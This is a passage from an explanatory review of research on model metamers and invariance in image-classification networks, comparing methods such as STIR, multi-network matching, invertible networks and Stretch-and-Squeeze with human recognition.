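The usual index gives the two standard networks a similarity of 0.967, slightly higher than that of the two robust ones. STIR gives them 0.605, far below the robust pair. These two scores aren't strictly on the same scale, because the usual index compares two networks, while STIR compares one network's responses to two sets of images. The contrast between the standard and robust pairs is therefore more informative than the gap between the two indices. The labels also support the STIR result. One standard network gave the other's metamers the same label only a third to a half of the time, though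 both had learned the same task from the same pictures.

The standard networks shared more of their invariances at early layers than at later ones, as did VGG16s trained from two different initializations. This fits the decline with depth that Feather's group saw in both people and networks. With adversarial training, the networks shared nearly as much at later layers as at early ones.

CKA can make STIR too high, because CKA is unaffected by any shift that is the same for all images. If descent in the toy example always starts from (0, 0), the metamers are (4, 4), (5, 5) and (10, 10). The left-pixel network outputs 10, 12 and 22 for them, each 2 more than for the corresponding target. STIR would then be a perfect 1, although the left-pixel network's output changes for every image.

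A harder version of the test searches for images that match in m₁ but differ as much as possible in m₂. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust networks, so Nanda and colleagues set this version aside. Its loss subtracts the distance in m₂ from the distance in m₁, so the search can accept a somewhat worse match in m₁ in exchange for a larger difference in m₂. Still, the result suggests that a STIR of 0.93 means the two networks agree on the matching images that an ordinary search finds, but not on all matching images.

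Equally robust networks can also differ in their invariances. The group trained ResNet18s with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART, which gave similar accuracy with and without attacks. STIR between networks trained by different methods was mostly around 0.5, and was highest between ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Two networks trained by the same method from different initializations shared far more of their invariances, so the training method seems to determine many of a robust network's invariances.

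More training data may also make a network's invariances less peculiar to it. When the group enlarged the training set by 5,000 pictures at a time, each version of the network shared more invariances with the one before, until the gain levelled off. Some of this would happen anyway, because each addition changes the training set proportionally less, with the first doubling it and the last enlarging it by an eighth. All of these measurements come from small pictures, and none involved human participants.

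### Matching several networks at once

If the mismatch comes from invariances peculiar to each network, an image that matches the target in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because it can't depend on an invariance that only one of them has. Lukas and colleagues tested this prediction. Their search starts from noise and takes ten steps to match the target in one network, then ten in the next, cycling through the group thousands of times. The standard convolutional group was ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18, and the standard transformer group was DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B and XCiT-S. They also tested robust versions of both groups, with no ResNet50 in the robust convolutional group. About 25 networks outside each group then classified the images.

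| Group matched | Late-stage images |
|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | Recognisable to other networks |
| Robust convolutional | Recognisable to other networks, with a checkerboard pattern in light areas |
| Standard transformers | Neither natural-looking nor recognisable |
| Robust transformers | Natural-looking, but poorly recognised by other networks |

Recognition of late-stage metamers averaged about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the group's earlier experiments. Recognition of early-stage metamers averaged only 48%, which is odd because they should be close copies of their targets. Switching between networks may have prevented the search from matching any of them well at the early stages.

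The success of the convolutional groups supports the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, but some improvement was almost certain. An image that matches the target for several networks must match it for each one, so adding a network can shrink the set of matching images but never enlarge it. In the toy example, the sum network and the left-pixel network together allow only (3, 5), the target itself. This happens because the two networks have no invariance in common, whether or not either one's invariance resembles a person's, so this result is not evidence either way about that resemblance. To separate the effect of adding networks from the effect of removing idiosyncratic invariances, researchers could compare four different designs with four copies of one design trained from different random starts.

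The failure of the standard transformers is more surprising, because their images also had to satisfy four networks. The search may have worked badly on transformers. Or transformers may share invariances that convolutional networks and people lack, which would make these invariances peculiar to a family of networks rather than to one network. STIR gives some support to the idea of families, since ResNets of different depths shared a good deal of their invariance.

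This study used networks and nine computed image measures as judges, not people, so it leaves open whether people would recognize the objects in the robust transformers' images. The researchers describe late-stage images from robust groups as close to reconstructions of the original. If people could name the objects in the transformers' images, human and network recognition would differ in the kind of case where Feather's group hoped to use one to predict the other. The researchers suggest that transformers keep the overall look of an image and lose fine details that other networks need. The choice of judges could also matter, because convolutional judges may share invariances with the convolutional groups. A recognition test with people, using the existing images, would help to settle this.

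### Accidents of training

The simplest explanation for idiosyncratic invariances is that training doesn't specify how a network should respond to unnatural images. Feather and colleagues point out that current networks have more adjustable weights than the training data can determine, so training selects one of many functions that fit the data. Those functions can agree on photographs and differ elsewhere, as the two toy networks do. This explanation predicts the STIR results for random starts, because the two networks in each standard pair differ only by chance.

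Invariances peculiar to one network may be avoidable. Adversarial training and the filtering in LowpassAlexNet both reduced them, and Feather's group expect that other changes to training or design could reduce them further. But every network they tested still had them at its late stages. The low STIR between robust training methods also suggests that a new constraint can leave plenty of room for new ones.

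### Whether people have invariances of their own

People might also have invariances that other people don't share. If a patch of static looked like a goldfinch to one person and to nobody else, the failures described so far might be normal for any system that recognises things, rather than a difference between networks and people.

Researchers can't check a person's invariances directly, because they can't generate metamers from a person's visual system as they can from a network. Instead, they usually generate images from a model and ask people about them, which can test a proposed invariance but can't discover an unexpected one. Even *MAME*, which adapts its search to each observer's answers, relies on a network for the directions in which it changes images.

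Feather's group reply that their modifications substantially reduced the idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. This is a good answer to the claim that they are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that people lack them. Evolution and experience could have given each person's brain its own idiosyncratic invariances.

Evidence suggests that people differ in a milder way. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate images that still looked like handwritten digits but lay between two categories for artificial networks, such as 3 and 7. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, and people disagreed about more than half of them.

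Wei and colleagues then adjusted classifiers to predict the answers. Training on the whole group's answers raised accuracy on these images by about 20%, and further training on one person's answers added about 5% when predicting that person's choices. The personal classifier did better than the group one for 241 of the 246 people, and the improvement was largest on the images that people disagreed about most. They also used pairs of personal classifiers to design images on which two particular people would disagree, and these images worked better than a random baseline.

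People do differ consistently in where they draw the line between two digits. This is a difference in invariances, because a small change to a stroke can alter one person's answer and not another's. Some of it may come from habits of answering, such as choosing 7 whenever in doubt, rather than from how the digit looks. Disagreeing about whether a digit is a 3 is also very different from one person seeing a goldfinch in a patch of static. The experiment could not have found an invariance of that kind, because the diffusion model kept the images close to real digits.

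### Keeping properties apart instead of discarding them

Feather's group suggests that brains may instead represent properties such as identity and pose separately, so that a later step can read one without the other. The same could apply to a word and the speaker's voice.

For a two-pixel image, such a system would output both the sum and the difference of the pixel values. It would represent (3, 5) as 8 and −2, and (4, 4) as 8 and 0. If the sum represents an object's identity and the difference represents its pose, the two images show the same object in different poses. Each pair of outputs matches only one image, so the representation has no metamers. A step that reads only the sum is still invariant to the difference.

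This could explain why training for a single task goes wrong. A network trained only to name objects can discard their pose, along with much else, without performing worse, and exactly what it discards may depend on its random starting weights. The group suggest that training on several tasks might encourage a network to represent such properties separately. If so, a brain might avoid these accidents of training by keeping the properties separate.

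Separation alone can't explain human recognition. The unnatural image (8, 0) also has a sum of 8, so a step that reads only the sum would give it the same identity as (3, 5). But people who see static when they look at a metamer don't identify it as the original object. Their recognition must also detect that the image doesn't look like any object. In the toy example, this means detecting that the difference is 8, when natural images always have a difference of −2.

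A *generative* model could recognize that an image is improbable under every category, because it estimates how likely the image is given each category. An ordinary classifier instead estimates how likely each category is given the image. Feather's group expect generative models to reduce the mismatch with human perception, and they cite signs that generative training brings networks closer to people on small-scale tasks. When they published in 2023, they knew of no way to build a generative model that could support human-level recognition at a large scale.

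## Images pushed as far from the original as the network allows

Most of the metamers discussed so far came from a search that stops at the first match it finds. In the two-pixel sum network, for example, the search that stopped at (7, 1) missed (8, 0), which matches equally well and lies further from the target. Such a search can therefore make a network's invariances look more human than they are. Some researchers instead look for the matching images that differ most from the original, as Nanda and colleagues did with their adversarial loss.

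### Joining one picture's scores to another's content

Jacobsen and colleagues call a network excessively invariant if someone can change what people see in a picture without changing the network's activations. Their invertible classifier can turn its final list of numbers back into a picture, so they can make such changes without a search. For ImageNet, 1,000 of those numbers are the category scores, and the rest don't affect the classification.

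The group builds a mismatched image by combining the scores from picture A with the unused numbers from picture B, then running the network backwards on the combined list. Suppose a two-pixel version outputs the sum and the difference of the pixels but classifies by the sum alone. A = (3, 5) has sum 8 and difference −2, and B = (9, 1) has sum 10 and difference 8. Combining A's sum with B's difference gives the image (8, 0). It lies 1.4 units from B and 7.1 from A, so a viewer would take it for B, but it has A's score.

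The same thing happened on ImageNet, where the combined images looked like B whatever A was, yet kept all 1,000 of A's scores. The group could therefore pair almost any content with any set of scores. They judged the images themselves instead of recruiting observers, but the swap replaces the whole subject of a picture and would be hard to miss. The images also looked fairly natural, so the failure isn't limited to ones that look like static.

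The result might be peculiar to invertible networks, so the group also tested an ordinary ResNet152. They found the same failure when they used gradient descent to alter one picture until its scores nearly matched another's, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with pairs of photographs.

Such an image shows two kinds of mistake at once. Suppose a network gives a slightly altered picture of a dog the same scores as a picture of a truck. The scores have changed from those of the original dog because of an alteration that people ignore, and they match the truck's despite a difference that people see. Jacobsen's group point out that the two mistakes differ only in which picture is used for comparison. This may be partly why adversarial training, which targets the first kind of mistake, also reduces the second.

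### Training a network to use all the evidence

The group found excessive invariance even in a task with no shortage of training data. The network had to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10, in a space of 100 dimensions. It classified every point correctly, yet the group could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one left unused, did not have this weakness, so the network had kept the information it needed but failed to use it.

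Jacobsen and colleagues blame *cross-entropy*, the usual training penalty, which is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Once one clue predicts the category reliably, the penalty gives the network little reason to use any others. They express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

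Here y is the correct category, x is the picture, s is the list of scores and n is the list of unused numbers. The last term is the information n adds about y once s is known. If a single clue determines the category, s can contain all the information about y, and the last term is then zero even if n contains the whole shape of the object. The network can then fail on pictures where that clue is missing.

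Their alternative adds a second classifier, which tries to read the category from n:

min over the network, max over the second classifier, of −log p_s(y) + log p_n(y)

The two probabilities are the ones the main and second classifiers give to the correct category. As the second classifier gets better at finding evidence in n, the network learns to leave less there. The group also added a term that keeps the training stable. They prove that the scores will then hold all the information about the category even after the pictures change, provided n reveals nothing about the category, the change doesn't make n more informative, and n and s don't reveal more together than separately.

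After ordinary training on handwritten digits, the group could gradually turn one digit into another without changing the network's scores. After training with the new objective, the same procedure changed only the digit's style.

They also built a test called shiftMNIST. In one version, each training picture contains an extra pixel whose position reveals the digit, and the test pictures lack it. In the other, each digit has its own kind of background texture in training, and the test pictures pair digits and textures at random. All the networks misclassified fewer than 1% of the training pictures but a much larger share of the altered test pictures.

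| Network | Training | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Ordinary | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible | Ordinary | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible | New objective | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The group report an improvement of up to about 38 points, but that figure compares an invertible network trained with the new objective to a ResNet, which has a different design. For the invertible network alone, the new objective adds 22 points with the pixel and 14 with the textures. The objective also needs access to all the information the classifier ignores, which an ordinary network doesn't provide.

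### Stretching a layer while holding one unit

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a search for distant images that works on ordinary networks. They call it Stretch-and-Squeeze, and Tausani and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It starts from a reference image t and has two goals:

minimise |u(x) − u(t)| and maximise ‖a(x) − a(t)‖

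The first goal is to keep the activation u of one output unit, such as the goldfish unit, at the level that t produces. The second is to move the representation a at a chosen layer as far as possible from that of t. The search uses an evolutionary method instead of gradient descent.

1. Draw 50 random codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Turn each code into an image with a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on photographs.
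3. Run the images through the network and measure how well each one meets the two goals.
4. Rank the images, shift the distribution of codes towards the best 30%, and draw 50 new codes.

The search repeats this for up to 500 rounds. An image ranks above another if it both lies farther from the reference and changes the unit's activation less. Suppose image P lies 10 units from the reference and changes the activation by 1, Q lies 20 units away and changes it by 3, and R lies 8 units away and changes it by 2. P ranks above R because it is better on both measures. P and Q are tied because each is better on one measure, and the search breaks the tie in favor of P because its activation is closer to the reference activation.

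Tausani's group pushed images away from the original at three depths in a standard and a robust ResNet50. Pushing at the pixel level mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and pushing at a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or produce several copies of the object.

With photographs as references, stretching the pixels moved the image about 281 units on average, while two photographs of the same category are about 143 units apart. A distance of 281 means a typical shift of 0.72 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so many dark areas must have become light and many light areas dark. When the group dropped the second goal, the search found images that excited the unit strongly but were no further from the reference than the random starting images.

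### How well people recognised the stretched images

Twenty-five people recruited online saw each image for 50 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then a mask of random noise. They chose one of 12 categories, such as goldfish, candle or minibus, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Each person judged 540 images, 360 of which were stretched versions of photographs.

People recognised the robust network's stretched images more often than the standard network's at every depth. Averaged over the three depths, the difference was 36.6 times its standard error. Recognition of the robust network's images fell with depth, by 4.7 standard errors from the pixels to the middle layer and by 4.9 from the middle layer to the late one.

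For the standard network, recognition was highest for images from the late layer, 7.5 standard errors above the pixel images, while the middle-layer and pixel images did not differ reliably. The published table also gives −8.4 for the late layer against the middle one, which would mean the late images were harder to recognise. The minus sign must be a mistake, because the late images were clearly easier to recognise than the pixel images and the middle ones were not.

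The group show people's accuracies in a plot and give exact figures for 12 observer networks, other networks that classified the same images. Six of the 12 had adversarial training. The observer networks also classified metamers of the same photographs. Scores are percentages correct.

| Images from | Layer | Metamers: standard observers | Metamers: robust observers | Stretched: standard observers | Stretched: robust observers |
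|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 99.9 | 98.9 | 39.7 | 22.4 |
| Standard ResNet50 | Middle | 93.9 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 25.6 |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late | 31.0 | 12.1 | 77.9 | 63.6 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Pixels | 99.8 | 98.9 | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Middle | 99.7 | 98.5 | 72.2 | 85.7 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Late | 99.4 | 99.0 | 72.1 | 88.8 |

The rise for the standard network is large with both kinds of observer. The fall for the robust network is less convincing here than in the human data, because robust observers recognised its late images slightly better than its middle ones, and the drop from 93.6% to 88.8% is about the size of the standard error.

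Participants also saw the images that excite each unit most. They recognised the robust network's images about as well as photographs, so testing only these images would have suggested that adversarial training had almost removed the mismatch. One weakness of the experiment is that participants saw a tick after each correct answer. Over 540 trials they may have learned which smears of colour went with which category, and this would raise the scores for badly distorted images.

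### Other training limits and transformers

The robust ResNet50 in the human test was trained to resist image changes of limited Euclidean length. The group repeated the experiment on a ResNet50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value, using only networks as observers. Observers with the same kind of training recognised its stretched images about equally well at every depth, or better at deeper layers. Recognition therefore does not generally fall with depth in robust networks. But these observers may share invariances with the network that produced the images, so people might not recognise them as well.

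The group also tested two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other taken from CLIP, both without adversarial training. As with the standard ResNet50, observer networks did worst when the search had stretched the pixels, and often failed to recognise those images. They did better when it had stretched a middle or late layer, with little difference between those two. They recognised CLIP's images slightly more often in all three cases.

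### Why the trend for standard networks reverses

For the standard ResNet50, metamers become harder to recognise when they are generated from deeper layers, while stretched images become easier. These results are compatible because depth has a different role in each method. A metamer has to match the original image's activations at the chosen layer, and deeper layers usually allow a wider range of images to match. Stretch-and-Squeeze holds the same single activation fixed whichever layer is chosen, and the layer only determines which differences the search rewards.

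Holding one unit fixed instead of a whole layer can't explain why the late stretched images are so recognisable, because a looser condition leaves more room for unrecognisable images. An exact metamer of a late layer, matched after all the routes through the network have rejoined, produces the same activation in every output unit. It would therefore also satisfy the single-unit condition, as would a great many other images.

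Pixel metamers and pixel-stretched images give different results because the search pushes the stretched images away from the original. Observers recognise almost all pixel metamers, which are nearly copies of the photograph, while a pixel-stretched image is about as far from a copy as the search can make it.

It may also explain why the two networks show opposite trends. In a standard network, patterns that people barely notice can move a late representation a long way, so the search may reach a large distance without disturbing the object, whereas in a robust network the search has to change something visible. Researchers could test this conjecture by running the standard network's late stretched images through the robust network. If it is right, the robust network should represent them as fairly close to the original photographs.

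Of the three differences between the methods, only the generator clearly favours recognisable images. Standard observers recognised 31.0% of the standard network's late metamers and 77.9% of its late stretched images, even though the stretched images had to meet a looser condition and the search pushed them away from the original. Tausani's group noticed that their images lacked the fine patterns typical of standard networks, and they think the generator strongly favours natural images.

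The generator is therefore probably the main reason for the gap at the late layer. It was trained on photographs, which makes it a much stronger prior than the smoothness penalty that Feather and colleagues tried on AlexNet. The same generator is used at every depth, so it can't produce the rise by itself, though it may help more at some depths than at others. Making late-layer metamers with the same generator would measure its effect directly.

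Incomplete searches may contribute to the rise. In a related experiment, which used each unit's preferred images as references, 87% of the standard network's pixel searches ran out of rounds before reaching the required activation, compared with 6% of its late-layer searches. The unfinished pixel images produced 77% of the unit's response to its best photograph, while the unfinished late-layer images produced 96%. The pixel images may therefore contain weaker evidence for the category, which could make them harder to recognise. However, the robust network's pixel searches also failed more often than its late-layer searches, yet its pixel images were the easiest to recognise.

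Tausani and colleagues describe metamers as far closer to their originals than two photographs of the same category are to each other. This is true at the robust network's late layer, where the distances are 8 and 239, but not at the standard network's, where they are 357 and 385. Either the search for the standard network's metamers failed, or the group measured the distance at a different point in the network from the one they had matched. The low recognition of these metamers agrees with earlier human results, but their distances don't reliably show how far a good match can be from its original.

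### Images on which two systems disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes generating images that two networks put in different categories, rather than comparing an image with an original, and asking people which category is right. Since people can't agree with both networks, every answer counts against at least one of them.

An image of this kind must be an adversarial example for at least one of the two networks, but not every adversarial example is an image of this kind, because some fool both networks in the same way. The search also needs no correct label, because people judge the image afterwards. A search for an ordinary adversarial example has to assume that people's answer stays the same as the image is altered.

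Reznik and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs of robust classifiers, but the pictures they made produced no clear winner among the four. Disagreement between two networks can help rank them, but it can't reveal an invariance that both networks have and people lack.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, compare any number of models at once, using small changes to a photograph. A model's sensitivity to a small change ε is

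d(ε) = ‖Jε‖

where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each pixel. For the two-pixel sum network, adding 0.1 to both pixels changes the output by 0.2. Adding 0.1 to one and subtracting it from the other changes nothing. The method then looks for the two changes, ε₁ and ε₂, that give the largest variance across the models in

log [ d(ε₁) / d(ε₂) ]

The ratio does not depend on overall scale, so doubling all of a model's outputs leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose one model has sensitivities of 4 and 1 to the two changes, a second has 1 and 1, and a third has 1 and 4. If people find both changes equally visible at the same size, the second model matches human perception best.

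The group tried this on four related models of early vision, all fitted to the same human ratings of distorted images. Random changes hardly distinguished the models, but the chosen pair did. For each model, the group rescaled the two changes until the model was equally sensitive to both, so a person should find them equally strong if the model is right. Both changes were visible for the simplest and the most complete models, but for each of the two intermediate models, one was obvious and the other was invisible. These results come from the researchers' own observations, not a formal experiment.

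The method also found image changes that distinguish standard from adversarially trained deep networks, and one architecture from another. But it only examines how a network responds to images very close to a photograph, so it doesn't test more distant metamers.

### Whether the worst case or a typical case is the fair test

If people share a network's invariances, every image that the network treats as the same as the original should also look the same to people. It makes sense to test this with the images that differ most from the original, because if people see even those as the same, they probably see the rest that way too.

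The worst case is of little use for ranking networks, though, and depends on how researchers measure distance. The pixel-stretched images from the robust ResNet50 lie about twice as far from their originals as other photographs of the same category do, yet people recognised them better than the same network's other stretched images. The true worst case would be the matching image that looks most different to people, but researchers can only approximate that difference with measures such as LPIPS. With a stronger search or a better measure, they could find images less recognisable than any published so far.

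A typical matching image is no easier to define. If every possible image counts equally, nearly all of the images that match a photograph probably look like static, because nearly all possible images do. If only photographs count, the matching images may almost all show the same kind of object. A search that starts from grey noise doesn't sample either group evenly.

The fair test therefore depends partly on what the network is for. Anyone using a classifier to block forbidden pictures has to consider the worst case, because an opponent can choose the image. For sorting holiday photographs, a search restricted to natural images is more relevant. But the results on shiftMNIST show that excessive invariance can also cause errors when nobody has searched for a bad image. The test digits looked ordinary, and removing a single pixel was enough to cause errors, although the researchers had planted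 that pixel as a clue.

Worst-case comparisons with human vision are also one-sided, because nobody can search a person's visual system this way. Stretch-and-Squeeze might narrow this gap, since it needs only recorded activations, not derivatives. The search produced much the same kinds of image when Tausani's group limited it to 1,000 of the middle layer's 200,704 activations, or even to 100. They suggest running it on neurons recorded in animals, so that the same search could be applied to a brain and a network.
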